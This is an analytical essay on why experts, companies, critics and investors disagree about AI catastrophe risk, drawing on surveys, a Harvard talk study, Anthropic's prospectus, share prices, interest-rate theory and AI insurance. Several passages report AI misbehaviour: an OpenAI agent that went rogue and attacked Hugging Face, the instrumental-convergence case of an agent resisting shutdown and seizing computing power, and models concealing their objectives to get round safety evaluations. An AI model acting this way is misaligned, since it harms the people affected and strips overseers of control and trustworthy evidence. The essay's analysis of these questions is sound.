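People in industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but only by 0.3 points over academics. Field's percentages imply that only about 14 people from industry and seven or eight safety researchers stated their occupation, so a gap of 0.3 could easily be chance. The 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers is too large for chance to explain easily, and industry salaries are unlikely to explain it either. But safety researchers also have an interest, because their jobs and grants depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

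Financial interests poorly explain the views of staff at the leading developers. Many own shares that would lose value if governments restricted AI, yet Nolan reported that more than 1,200 AI workers asked Washington to help prepare for a slowdown. Anthropic's head of alignment science gave odds above 10% that AI will kill humanity within a decade, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that he still works there. Alexander writes that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

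These cases show that money doesn't always override people's judgment of the risk, but it could still influence that judgment on average. Someone who gives up a fortune attracts attention, but nobody would notice a colleague whose shares have gradually made the danger seem smaller to them.

Money may also have more effect on what people decide to do about a risk than on how large they think it is. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% needs a reason to keep building, and a salary could make a weak reason look strong. The argument that a careful company makes the AI race safer is convenient for the people who work at one, and nobody has measured whether it is true. If money has this effect, employees and outsiders could give the same probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to stop.

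Anthropic's share sale could help test whether financial interests affect how people judge AI risk. A researcher could ask the same employees about the risk, and about what the company should do, before and after they become free to sell most of their shares in spring 2027. If they became more worried once their wealth no longer depended on Anthropic, that would be much better evidence of such an effect than a comparison of people who chose different careers.

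### The charge that the warnings are strategic

Many critics think AI companies' warnings serve the companies' own interests. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidential papers for their share sales in the same two weeks that they published warnings about frontier AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Donald Trump's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors (The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026)). In August he wrote that Dario Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", but "we believe it is too powerful to centralize" (Fortune (2026)). By September he was dismissing calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

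Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, made a similar accusation when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. After Anthropic warned in 2025 about a cyberattack that used AI, he told a US senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). Regulatory capture means companies shape the rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller rivals.

Other critics want more restraint on the industry. Stop AI, a protest movement, calls the companies' promises empty. Gary Marcus, an academic known for attacking AI hype, said their talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", according to an Agence France-Presse story in The Star. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press that people were "once again" discussing existential risk while neglecting current dangers, such as military AI already used to kill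 people (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)).

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the danger is real and blames the companies for it. He told Democracy Now! that OpenAI's rogue agent was a "canary in the coal mine" and that Silicon Valley's leaders want to "replace humans". Sacks also distrusts what the companies are doing, but he and Tegmark can't both be right about the danger.

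The companies deny that their concern about AI risk is insincere. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei denied responsibility for the public's sense of doom but acknowledged a problem of trust (Fortune (2026)). He said critics should concentrate on a different failing "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

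### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026, Alexander argued that all the stories of a corporate plot are "clearly false". He pointed out that experts outside the companies worry too, citing first the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio turned to campaigning the same year.

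This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger, but the sincerity of professors doesn't show that executives are sincere. The evidence also doesn't establish Alexander's further claim that outsiders are "just as concerned", because nobody has asked comparable samples of academics and frontier developers the same question. Some of his examples also have ties to the companies. Hinton worked at Google until he resigned, and Paul Christiano, whom Alexander lists among those who left OpenAI, had joined the board of its non-profit a month before the essay appeared.

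Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. He proposed much the same remedy in September 2026.

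This is Alexander's best argument, because a belief adopted in 2013 can't have been meant to raise a share price in 2026. It applies more to Amodei than to OpenAI, though. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of how Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired, suggested in 2017 that OpenAI might form a coalition of AI developers to avert an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Amodei also worked at OpenAI then, and he and Brockman apparently wanted different things from the company. A warning that OpenAI issues today could come from concern about AI risk or from a wish to raise money and win.

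Finally, Alexander says that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". A company that announces that its product might kill everyone gives customers a reason to leave and lawmakers a reason to restrict it. The White House has also reacted badly to the warnings, so they would be a strange way for Anthropic to seek favourable rules from this administration.

That argument is much weaker, because companies sometimes follow foolish strategies, and warning about risk may not have been foolish. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus did not stop it from raising a record sum. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams needed to get models certified, while start-ups would struggle. So the companies could gain from such rules even if they asked for them out of fear.

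### What the strategic explanations predict

Anthropic announced the delay to its next model after its listing, even though the delay could cost shareholders money. This is evidence against the idea that the warnings were marketing for a share sale, because they should then have faded once the shares were sold. However, most employees still couldn't sell their shares, and a reputation for caution can attract business customers after a listing as well as before it.

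If AI companies wanted to burden competitors, we would expect them to ask for rules that are expensive to follow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised Amodei for asking for too little. He wanted transparency rules first and binding ones later, although even a fairly light transparency law, California's SB 53, had passed only in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. The article called his approach "negligently risky" if he was right about how little time remained. Mild transparency rules would do little to burden start-ups, but they are also a surprisingly small request from someone who expects a catastrophe soon. Amodei may have asked for what he thought Congress would pass. He has since published a fuller plan for legislation.

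The distraction theory predicts that companies will avoid talking about harm that AI already causes. The Associated Press listed data centres, surveillance, warfare and hacking among the awkward subjects that talk of existential risk pushes aside. Amodei didn't fit this prediction on hacking, because he gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down. But OpenAI's agents carried out that attack, so he was drawing attention to a rival's failure. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi can't settle whether executives mean to distract people, because they tested only whether warnings about existential risk distract readers, and an executive could try to do so and fail.

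A sincere belief can also be used strategically. According to ABC News, the companies saw Jacob Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders. An executive can fear AI and also notice that saying so helps to recruit researchers, please customers and get a hearing in Washington. The executive may then choose the timing, audience and proposed remedy for advantage.

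Evidence that Amodei is sincere does not answer Sacks's objection that the rules Amodei prefers would concentrate power, and proof that he was acting from self-interest would not make AI any safer. His critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so both might benefit from lighter regulation. Studying what AI agents have done is a more useful way to judge whether they could escape control than studying anyone's motives.

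### Familiarity with the arguments

Field suggests, more charitably, that sceptics may not know the arguments they are rejecting. One such argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that an intelligent agent will tend to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal. An agent whose only aim is to keep a hospital's computers running has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down, because it can't maintain the computers once it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power and wider access. It can have these reasons without hating people or fearing death, though someone unfamiliar with the argument may assume that a dangerous AI would have to do both.

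In Field's survey, people who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals were also more likely to think that we can always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. These views are clusters of beliefs that tended to go together, so an individual expert may not fit either one.

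Those who held the "tool" view knew less about AI safety. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to be less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

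Field's abstract understates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It puts the figure at only 21%, but in the results that is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little. Most of the experts therefore did not know the concept well, but at least 37% had heard of it, and the true figure is higher if anyone chose "heard of it".

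The survey can't show that learning about safety makes people worry, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. These few researchers knew the terms and were very worried, so they alone could have produced much of the weak correlation. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply.

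Field included an experiment that could have separated learning from self-selection. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Three passages warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no clear effect. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is a poor proxy for years of study.

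Sceptics can make the same accusation in reverse. Field found that the most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning. When Grace (2017) asked machine-learning researchers whether concern about future AI risks came from misunderstanding their field, most of the 118 who answered thought it largely did. Grace concluded from their explanations that many thought AI could handle only narrow, well-specified problems and that a system able to live "a successful life as a rat" was very far off.

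That objection is much weaker now that AI agents can complete long software tasks and break into companies' computers. Researchers who relied on it in 2017 had reason to change their minds even if they had read nothing about AI safety, so events can close part of a perception gap that arguments had not closed.

Insiders may also have seen evidence that others can't, which could explain their alarm. Axios notes that staff at the leading companies work with models weeks before the public does and see early training data for later ones. But if academics without such access are just as worried, as Alexander says, secret evidence can't be the main reason for concern. The academics' agreement would also make the companies' warnings more credible.

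### The Harvard survey

A survey at Harvard University recorded people's opinions before and after they heard the case that AI poses an extinction risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions.

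In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched survey answers from before and after the event for 89 of about 180 attendees. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because a few people moving up one range can shift the median by 20 points. The average rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

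People who had known little about the subject changed most:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. The experts were self-described, and only two of them lowered their estimates, so their result may be due to chance.

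Newcomers evidently responded to what they heard. They may have learned something, or an articulate advocate may simply have persuaded them over the course of an hour, in which case an hour with LeCun might have moved them the other way. Some may have felt pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about human extinction, and its median estimate beforehand was already about ten times the typical researcher's in 2023. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study.

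One result is hard to reconcile with Field's explanation. Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the arguments gave roughly the same estimates as people who knew little. Afterwards, the better-informed people gave lower estimates on average, because the newcomers' estimates had risen above theirs. In this audience, greater familiarity did not go with greater worry. It may among machine-learning researchers, a very different group, but any general claim that knowledge increases worry would have to explain both results.

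A better study would randomly assign people to hear the strongest case for concern, the strongest case against it, both, or neither, and ask for their views again months later. It would need participants who were not drawn to the study by an interest in extinction.

### Distance from the technology

Knowing a technology well can also make people less sure about it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed this idea while studying nuclear missile guidance systems. The engineers who produced a missile's accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how much judgement the figures involved. People far from the programme, including its opponents, also doubted the figures. Those in between, who were committed to the missiles but had not done the measurements, were the most confident. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because uncertainty, plotted against distance from the technology,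 dips in the middle.

The theory predicts how certain people will be, not how worried. Someone in the trough could be certain that AI is safe or that it will kill everyone. O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports the theory, but they did not measure how certain each researcher was.

Kestin and Soares measured confidence on a five-point scale. It rose by 0.30 points on average and by 0.80 among people who had known little about the subject. A little knowledge made people much more confident, as MacKenzie might have expected. However, this was knowledge of the arguments about AI, not closeness to the technology, and the larger rise doesn't mean that newcomers ended up more confident than experts.

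It is easy to find individual cases for and against the theory. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not have a probability estimate for extinction, and Christiano stressed that his own figures had no precise model behind them, as the theory predicts for people close to the technology. But LeCun helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, and Field describes him as believing that the risk of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. An engineer who trains models, a safety researcher who tests them and a professor who devised the underlying mathematics could each be considered closest to the technology, and the theory's predictions depend on which one is chosen.

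None of these studies measured how certain investors are, but the little evidence available suggests that they are not in the trough, even though depending on AI without building it would seem to put them there. Caldecott found that few investors had worked out their beliefs about AI. Their optimism also fell sharply between Just Capital's surveys, which would be odd if they were sure of their views.

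### Feeling

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people who think a technology is very beneficial tend to think it carries little risk. In practice, though, high benefit and high risk often go together, because society usually abandons things that are dangerous and useless. Slovic proposed that people base both judgements on a general good or bad feeling about the technology, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic.

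In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues gave students information about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Some read only about benefits and others only about risks. Students who read that the benefits were high often lowered their estimate of the risk, although they had learned nothing new about it. In another experiment, the link between high benefit and low risk grew stronger when students had to answer quickly, presumably because they had less time to consider risk and benefit separately.

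The German study by Brauner and colleagues found a similar pattern in opinion on AI. People who saw more benefit usually saw less risk, and the link was much stronger among the public than among experts. Experts may know enough about particular uses of AI to rely less on a general feeling about it.

Feeling may not be the cause, though. A translator who expects AI to take her work has good reason, even when calm, to think it is risky and of little benefit to her. The German study collected ratings only once and gave participants no new information, so it can't distinguish her from someone who simply dislikes AI. The theory also doesn't explain why Amodei expects enormous benefits from AI and also fears a catastrophe.

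The theory suggests that investors who have made money from AI shares will feel good about AI and so see less danger in it, though this too is an inference. In Just Capital's April 2026 survey, 82% of investors expected AI to worsen unemployment and 76% thought it would be good for society overall, so at least 58% must have believed both. Most of them could therefore see a serious harm in something they liked. A stronger test would be to ask the same investors about AI's dangers shortly before and after a sharp fall in AI shares. If they judged AI more dangerous after the fall, when only share prices had changed, their feelings would be a likely reason.

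## What share prices, interest rates and insurance reveal

Share prices, interest rates and insurance premiums can measure what people believe about AI risk when their money depends on it. They are much more useful for judging damage that people would survive than for judging extinction, which would leave nobody to collect a payment.

### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, devoted about 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Those pages contained roughly 69,800 of the filing's 240,000 words. Besides the well-known warning about existential risk, the filing included several more specific ones. Anthropic told investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Its models also do a growing share of its research, including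 safety research, so a misaligned model could damage that work and the training of later models.

Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An investor who took this seriously would trust the company's reassuring test results less.

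Lawyers list risks broadly because leaving one out can be expensive. Under American law, investors can sue a company whose prospectus left out an important risk, and they don't have to prove that it meant to mislead them. Anthropic sold roughly 980 million shares at $83 each. If an AI disaster that the prospectus had not mentioned cut the price to $53, the buyers could claim up to $30 a share, or about $29 billion in total, unless Anthropic could show that the shares had fallen for other reasons.

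Dario Amodei had also publicly put the odds of extinction at 10% to 25%, so a prospectus that ignored the subject would have looked evasive. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

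Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus was too calm. He said it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound as much as possible like a normal business. He also pointed out that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, the first step in Paul Christiano's argument for catastrophe, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

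Mowshowitz is persuasive about extinction, which takes up very little of the long prospectus. He is less persuasive about misalignment in general, since the prospectus's warning that models conceal their objectives is not reassuring. He also thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. He had read the prospectus as ruling out any slowdown unless the rest of the industry joined, but a month later Anthropic delayed its next model alone, which gives his view some support.

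Chakravorti thinks the prospectus neglects harm to everyone except shareholders. He has worked with Oxfam to compile a register of 103 AI risks and the people harmed, including a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor who lost some skill after relying on AI. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. He wants the company to publish a second document about risks to the public.

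Some of his examples don't involve Anthropic's products, so it is not surprising that its prospectus doesn't mention them. But he is right that a harm can be large and still cost shareholders nothing.

### How the shares traded

Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, passing the previous record of $75 billion, which SpaceX had set in June. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports a total raise of $119.5 billion for the company.

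People who bought the shares got very little control over how careful the company will be. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally chooses a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Buyers therefore paid $83 a share knowing that the directors could lawfully give up some profit for safety.

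Trading began on 19 November, a bad day for technology shares. The first trade was at $111.50, but the price fell to about $97 within half an hour while the Nasdaq index lost 2.3% on the day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). American share indexes were at seven-month lows, as Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported. Over the next two weeks the price moved a great deal:

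| Date | Price | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close | Share prices fell generally |
| 24 November | $81.91 at the close, after a low of $75.61 | AI shares had been falling |
| 27 November | About $91.90 at the close | The price had begun to recover |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close | Anthropic announced its training delay |
| 2 December | $111.78 at the close | Most large technology shares fell |
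| 3 December | About $121 at the close | The share price set another record |
| 4 December | $114.44 soon after the opening | AI shares fell sharply |

The figure for 24 November is from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The Chinese securities newspaper 中国证券报 gives the price for 2 December and values the company at $1.5 trillion in *道指七连涨、美股科技股承压，Anthropic股价创收盘新高* (2026). Another Chinese report, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), covers the morning of 4 December, when the shares touched $124.17 and then fell to 5.45% below the previous close within 17 minutes of the opening.

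Between 24 November and 3 December the price rose by about 48%. Investors' view of whether AI will destroy humanity is unlikely to have changed much in those seven trading days. Something else was moving the price, and a simple model of what a share is worth helps explain what it could have been.

### Why a share price is weak evidence about extinction

A share is worth the money its owner can expect to receive from it, discounted because the money comes later and may not come at all. If a company's payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate, the price is

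price = next year's payment ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is the annual return investors demand for holding the share. Suppose a share will pay $3 next year, the payments will grow by 7% a year, and investors require a 10% return. The price is then $3 ÷ (0.10 − 0.07), or $100.

If there is a 1% chance each year that an accident destroys this company and no other, buyers will want the good years to make up for the possible loss. This has the same effect as adding one percentage point to the required return, so the price falls to 3 ÷ (0.11 − 0.07), or $75. (A year-by-year calculation gives about $73.) Even this small risk should therefore cut the price by about a quarter, which gives shareholders good reason to care about it.

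However, an observer who saw the price drop to $75 could not tell that an accident was the reason. If expected growth fell from 7% to 6%, the price would also be 3 ÷ 0.04, or $75. Small changes in expected growth could also explain large moves in a price like Anthropic's. By the same formula, an increase of only 1.2 percentage points could raise the price of a share paying $3 from $81.91 to $121. Anthropic actually pays no dividends, so its buyers have to guess at profits many years away, and small changes in those guesses can move the price a long way. Those movements would hide the effect of a slightly higher risk of disaster.

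The risk of extinction is even harder to detect in share prices, because no investment pays out after extinction. If the 1% yearly risk were of an event that killed everyone, investors could not protect themselves by swapping shares in the AI company for shares in a supermarket, so the risk would give them no reason to value the AI company less relative to the supermarket.

The owner could still sell everything and spend the money while there is time. If many people did that, all share prices would fall together. Both shares might drop from $100 to $75, but they would still be equal in price, so an analyst who compared AI companies with the rest of the market would see nothing unusual.

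Many people who fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction also think AI companies would become extremely valuable shortly before any such catastrophe. News that AI is improving faster than expected could therefore make an investor both more afraid and more willing to buy AI companies' shares.

### Market reactions to the warnings and the delay

It might be easier to learn from how prices changed when people received new information about AI safety. Economists do this with event studies, which estimate how much a share would have moved on a given day from its history and the rest of the market, then attribute any difference from the actual movement to the news. There appears to be no sound event study of either the September warnings or the November training delay, and the available prices are a poor substitute.

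In September, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic, but both companies get most of their value from other businesses. Some prediction markets offered bets on Anthropic's value, and Mowshowitz used them to estimate that news of slower revenue growth had cut it by about 4%. A researcher could look for a similar change after Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, but Amodei called for a slowdown four days later, so the effects of the two warnings would be difficult to separate.

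The November delay looks more useful as evidence, because Anthropic's shares were trading by then. Amodei announced the delay before the market opened on 30 November, and the shares opened about 7% higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They closed up 15.86%, which added $190 billion to the company's value (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). The rise alone doesn't show that investors reward caution.

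The wider market's rise explains little of the jump. The Nasdaq gained 1.45% that day, so even if Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the index, about 13 percentage points would remain. But nobody knew how the shares normally moved, because economists usually estimate this from months of trading and these had traded on only six earlier days. They had gained about 12% between 24 and 27 November, and they gained another 8% on 3 December, both times without a safety announcement on the same scale.

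Other news could also have caused the jump. Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to find new ways of defeating encryption. Some experts thought the claims were overblown, but on Monday Reuters reported that the company had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose more than 10%, which a delay in training an Anthropic model would not easily explain. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because the same news suggested its models were unusually capable.

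정 mentions two further explanations, that the safety measures increased trust in Anthropic and that bargain hunters were buying shares that had recently traded below the offer price. Trading volume was 2.3 times that of the previous session, but that session was the Friday after Thanksgiving, when American markets close early.

The cost of the delay would be hard to detect even in a perfect study. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks late, the company's value would fall by about 1.1%, or $14 billion, at a required return of 10% a year. The shares often moved by more than that in an hour. If the delay also made an expensive accident slightly less likely, the two effects could cancel out. The price change is therefore consistent with investors welcoming the delay, disliking it or thinking about encryption instead.

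### The interest-rate test

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation, should rise if people expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction. They propose this as a test that avoids the problem of comparing one company with another.

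Their reasoning starts with a person deciding whether to spend money now or save it. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less need to save, because an extra dollar will matter less then. Someone who expects to be dead in ten years also has less reason to save. If enough people try to save less and borrow more, lenders can demand higher interest. A standard formula combines the two effects:

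*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* (rho) is people's ordinary impatience, and *g* is the yearly growth they expect in their own spending. *γ* (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and *δ* (delta) is the yearly probability of extinction.

For example, if *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, expected growth is 1.5% and nobody fears extinction, the real interest rate should be 2.5%. If people came to expect growth of 10% a year, the rate should rise to 11%. If they expected 1.5% growth and a 2% yearly chance of extinction, the rate should be 4.5%.

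The formula can also translate the estimates of people who worry about AI into interest rates. This table spreads each estimate evenly over its period and assumes that the disaster would kill the lender:

| Estimate | Yearly risk | Effect on the real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| One median among AI researchers in 2023: 5% over 100 years | 0.05% | +0.05 percentage points |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic: at least 10% over 10 years | 1% or more | At least +1 point |
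| Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board: 15% over 3 years | 5.3% | More than +5 points |

On 4 December 2026, two-year US government bonds yielded 4.8% and ten-year bonds 5.02%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). These yields include compensation for inflation, so real rates were lower. Christiano's estimate alone should add more than the entire two-year yield. If the theory is right, bond investors as a whole do not share his view. Hubinger's estimate would be much harder to rule out, because an increase of one percentage point could easily be hidden within a 5% yield. The typical researcher's estimate would be undetectable. The test is good at detecting widespread belief in imminent catastrophe but almost useless for the smaller risks that many researchers accept.

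Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth, as the formula predicts. Older evidence suggests that fear of death reduces saving. In 1986, the economist Joel Slemrod reported that Americans saved a smaller share of their income in years when nuclear war seemed more likely, which he measured with the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But many other things also affected saving during the Cold War. In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low rates at the time that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within the next few decades.

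Critics can reply that the bond market is wrong about AI. Most buyers of government bonds are pension funds, banks and governments, which may never have considered extinction and often have to own bonds regardless. A few worried investors could not move such a huge market. Chow and his colleagues answer that anyone who knows better can bet that interest rates will rise, and profit when other investors change their minds, before any disaster. But the bet may lose money for years first. If the disaster comes soon after other investors notice the danger, as Christiano's timetable would allow, those who made the bet will have little time to spend the profit.

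Fear of AI can also make people save more, which pushes interest rates down. A translator who thinks AI will take her work in three years has good reason to save now. So does anyone who expects a survivable catastrophe, such as an attack that ruins many businesses, because a dollar would be worth more to them once they were poorer. If people feared both unemployment and extinction, the opposing effects on saving might cancel out and leave interest rates unchanged.

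The growth half of the formula has a similar weakness. If most of the gains from AI go to people who own AI companies, everyone else's spending may hardly grow, and they will have no reason to save less. A high interest rate would be ambiguous too, because the formula predicts one whether people expect AI to bring rapid growth or human extinction. Rates also rise because of government borrowing, inflation and central banks. In early December, investors saw a roughly 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate within days, which affects bond yields regardless of views on AI.

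Studying changes over short periods can reduce these problems. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, including those on inflation-protected bonds. They should have risen if each new model had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer. Andrews and Farboodi interpret the fall as a sign that investors came to expect slower growth in spending, or thought extreme outcomes less likely, or both. They found little evidence that a change in uncertainty about growth was responsible.

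This is a better test than the level of interest rates, because slow influences such as an ageing population barely change within a few weeks. But a release affects prices only if it differs from what investors expected. If they expected a brilliant model and got a merely good one, yields could fall even though AI had improved and investors still thought it would transform the economy. Only a limited number of major models came out in those two years, and news about jobs and inflation could also have moved yields during the weeks studied. The study also predates the models and attacks of 2026.

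The events of 4 December show how hard it is to separate these influences. AI shares fell sharply after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, and the ten-year yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02%. Under the formula, the lower yield could mean that investors expected less growth from AI. But the government had also reported that the United States lost 6,000 jobs in November, which led traders to expect fewer interest-rate rises in 2027. Some investors were also moving money from falling shares into government bonds for safety.

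### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Insurance comes closer to putting a price on a particular AI failure, but many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. One exclusion W.R. Berkley proposed would apply to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could include claims against a company that merely sold a product with AI in it. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

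Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They let insurers remove claims related to generative AI from general liability cover, the ordinary policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property.

Insurers gave two main reasons. They have too little experience of AI failures to know how often claims will occur. An underwriter at Mosaic, a specialist insurer, called the output of language models too much of a "black box". Insurers also fear that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could cover a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but would struggle if a single AI mistake caused losses at 10,000 companies.

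An example shows why the second problem is so serious. An insurer sells AI cover to 1,000 companies at $300,000 per policy and collects $300 million. Each policy pays $10 million if the customer's AI agent causes a disaster, and each customer has a 2% chance of one in a given year.

| | If failures are independent | If every customer uses the same faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $200 million | $200 million |
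| A typical year | About 20 claims | No claims |
| A very bad year | About 40 claims, or $400 million | 1,000 claims, or $10 billion |

When failures are independent, the insurer profits in most years and can survive the bad ones. When they all come from the same model, it makes $300 million in 49 years out of 50 and faces ruin in the other, even though each customer is no more likely to suffer a loss. An insurer can therefore refuse to cover AI without thinking that accidents are especially likely, so exclusions are weaker evidence of danger than they first appear. Many insurers similarly stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, until the US government agreed to share the largest losses.

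Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a company that tests AI systems, began to offer cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses caused by faulty AI. The policy can pay if a model performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Munich Re has insured against the poor performance of AI models since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and independent tests, to give customers a reason to make their agents safer before they buy cover.

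These policies can price operational risk more clearly than shares can, because a policy specifies the loss, the period and the most the insurer will pay. If an insurer believes there is a 2% chance that an agent will cause a $10 million loss this year, the expected claim is $200,000. If new incidents raise that estimate to 4%, the expected claim doubles, and the insurer has to charge more or stop selling the policy. Unlike the insurer, the customer's shareholders gain if its AI performs very well, so the shares might rise in the same week that the insurance doubles in price.

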